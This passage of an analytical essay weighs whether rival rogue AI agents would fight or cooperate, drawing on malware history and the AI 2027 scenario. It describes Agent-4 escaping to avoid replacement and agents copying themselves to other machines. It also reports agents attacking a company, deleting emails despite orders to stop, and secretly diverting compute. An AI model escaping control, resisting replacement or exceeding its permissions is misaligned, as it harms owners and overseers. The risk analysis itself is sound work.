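Rivalry would also depend on how much each group wanted. Two groups with modest needs could share a network and stop expanding once they had enough hosts. Groups that always wanted more would eventually meet and have to fight or keep renegotiating. If Anderson is right, periods of peace between groups might be short.

### The rogue replication scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an AI race led by a fictional company, OpenBrain. In one ending, OpenBrain learns that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, an alternative version by a different author, uncontrolled AIs begin to replicate in mid-2026, and Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer model.

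This timeline contains two kinds of rogue AI. The first replicates early but is "too dumb" to matter much at that stage. The second is a leading company's strongest model, which leaves to avoid being shut down. The author compares several scenarios and says the post isn't an attempt to work out which is most plausible, so it would be unfair to score the dates as confident predictions. They can still be compared with what happened.

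By early December 2026 nobody had publicly documented an AI population replicating beyond its developers' reach, so events are behind the scenario on that point. Agents' abilities are closer to it, since Air and colleagues' agents had already installed working copies of a model on other machines in most of their attempts. Serious trouble also came in the middle of the year, as the scenario predicted. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves and about 700 of them attacked another company, though these agents had an owner and did not need to copy themselves.

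Earlier, in March, David Krueger, the founder of the organisation Evitable, described three incidents that had occurred within three weeks in Fortune (2026). An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails despite her orders to stop, and a third secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger called this a pattern. The incidents show agents acting against the wishes of the people around them, and the third resembles the search for resources in the scenario. But each involved a single agent, and none is evidence that agents were replicating.

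By the scenario's dates, Agent-4 would have about fifteen months of progress over the early replicators and could probably take over any host that both could use. The older AIs might survive on small devices that Agent-4 couldn't use or didn't need. Displacement would then protect people only from the weaker agents, and would leave the most capable one with more hosts.

A smaller gap could lead to a longer contest. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were close together at the start of 2026. In its scenario, OpenBrain's two main rivals are only a month behind it going into 2027. If models from all three escaped at about the same time, none might be strong enough to displace the others quickly. The models would have more reason to bargain, and people would have more time to act while the outcome was uncertain.

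### Where the comparisons with malware and digital organisms fail

Human operators started the fights between malware families and could also end them. They wanted money or notoriety, so agents without operators might have less reason to evict each other. But police can arrest operators, and operators can lose interest, as the owners of Hide 'n' Seek apparently did. Neither would stop an uncontrolled agent, though it would have to maintain itself, which the agents in Emergence AI's simulated towns often failed to do. On balance, the lack of an operator favours the pessimists, because operators' arrests and changes of plan have stopped botnets that rivals had failed to eliminate.

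Foresight mostly favours the agents too. Unlike the parasites that destroyed whole populations in Stringmol, AI agents could choose to take less from their hosts. The hosts' owners would suffer less each day, but the agents would last longer, and people couldn't count on them to wipe each other out. But foresight doesn't guarantee restraint, because an agent that expects a small rival to grow has a reason to attack it early.

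The ability to negotiate has more mixed effects. Malware can't bargain, and the people who wrote the Netsky and Bagle worms mostly exchanged insults. Agents that reached agreements would waste less effort on fighting, which weakens one of the main arguments that rivalry limits the danger. Bystanders would benefit from the peace, at least until the agents used their combined resources for something worse. If the agents were multiplying fast anyway, fighting would have done little to slow them, so an agreement might reduce the damage without adding many more agents.

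Like copies of a malware program, copies of an AI model are identical, but they also make judgements, and they tend to make the same ones. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one unusual input can make every agent of the same kind fail at once, and that this can look like genuine agreement. Defenders could exploit this sameness, because a trap that works on one copy may work on thousands. But thousands of copies could also turn against people at the same moment without having planned it. Anderson calls such events "sudden turns" and recommends that companies use models from a different family to monitor agents.

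Rivals running on the same model would be easier to remove than rivals on different models, because defenders could use one trap for all of them, which supports the optimists. But the same input would also be more likely to turn them all at once, so an attack could come more suddenly, which supports the pessimists. Running on the same model doesn't prevent rivalry, since identical instances sabotaged each other when their tasks conflicted.
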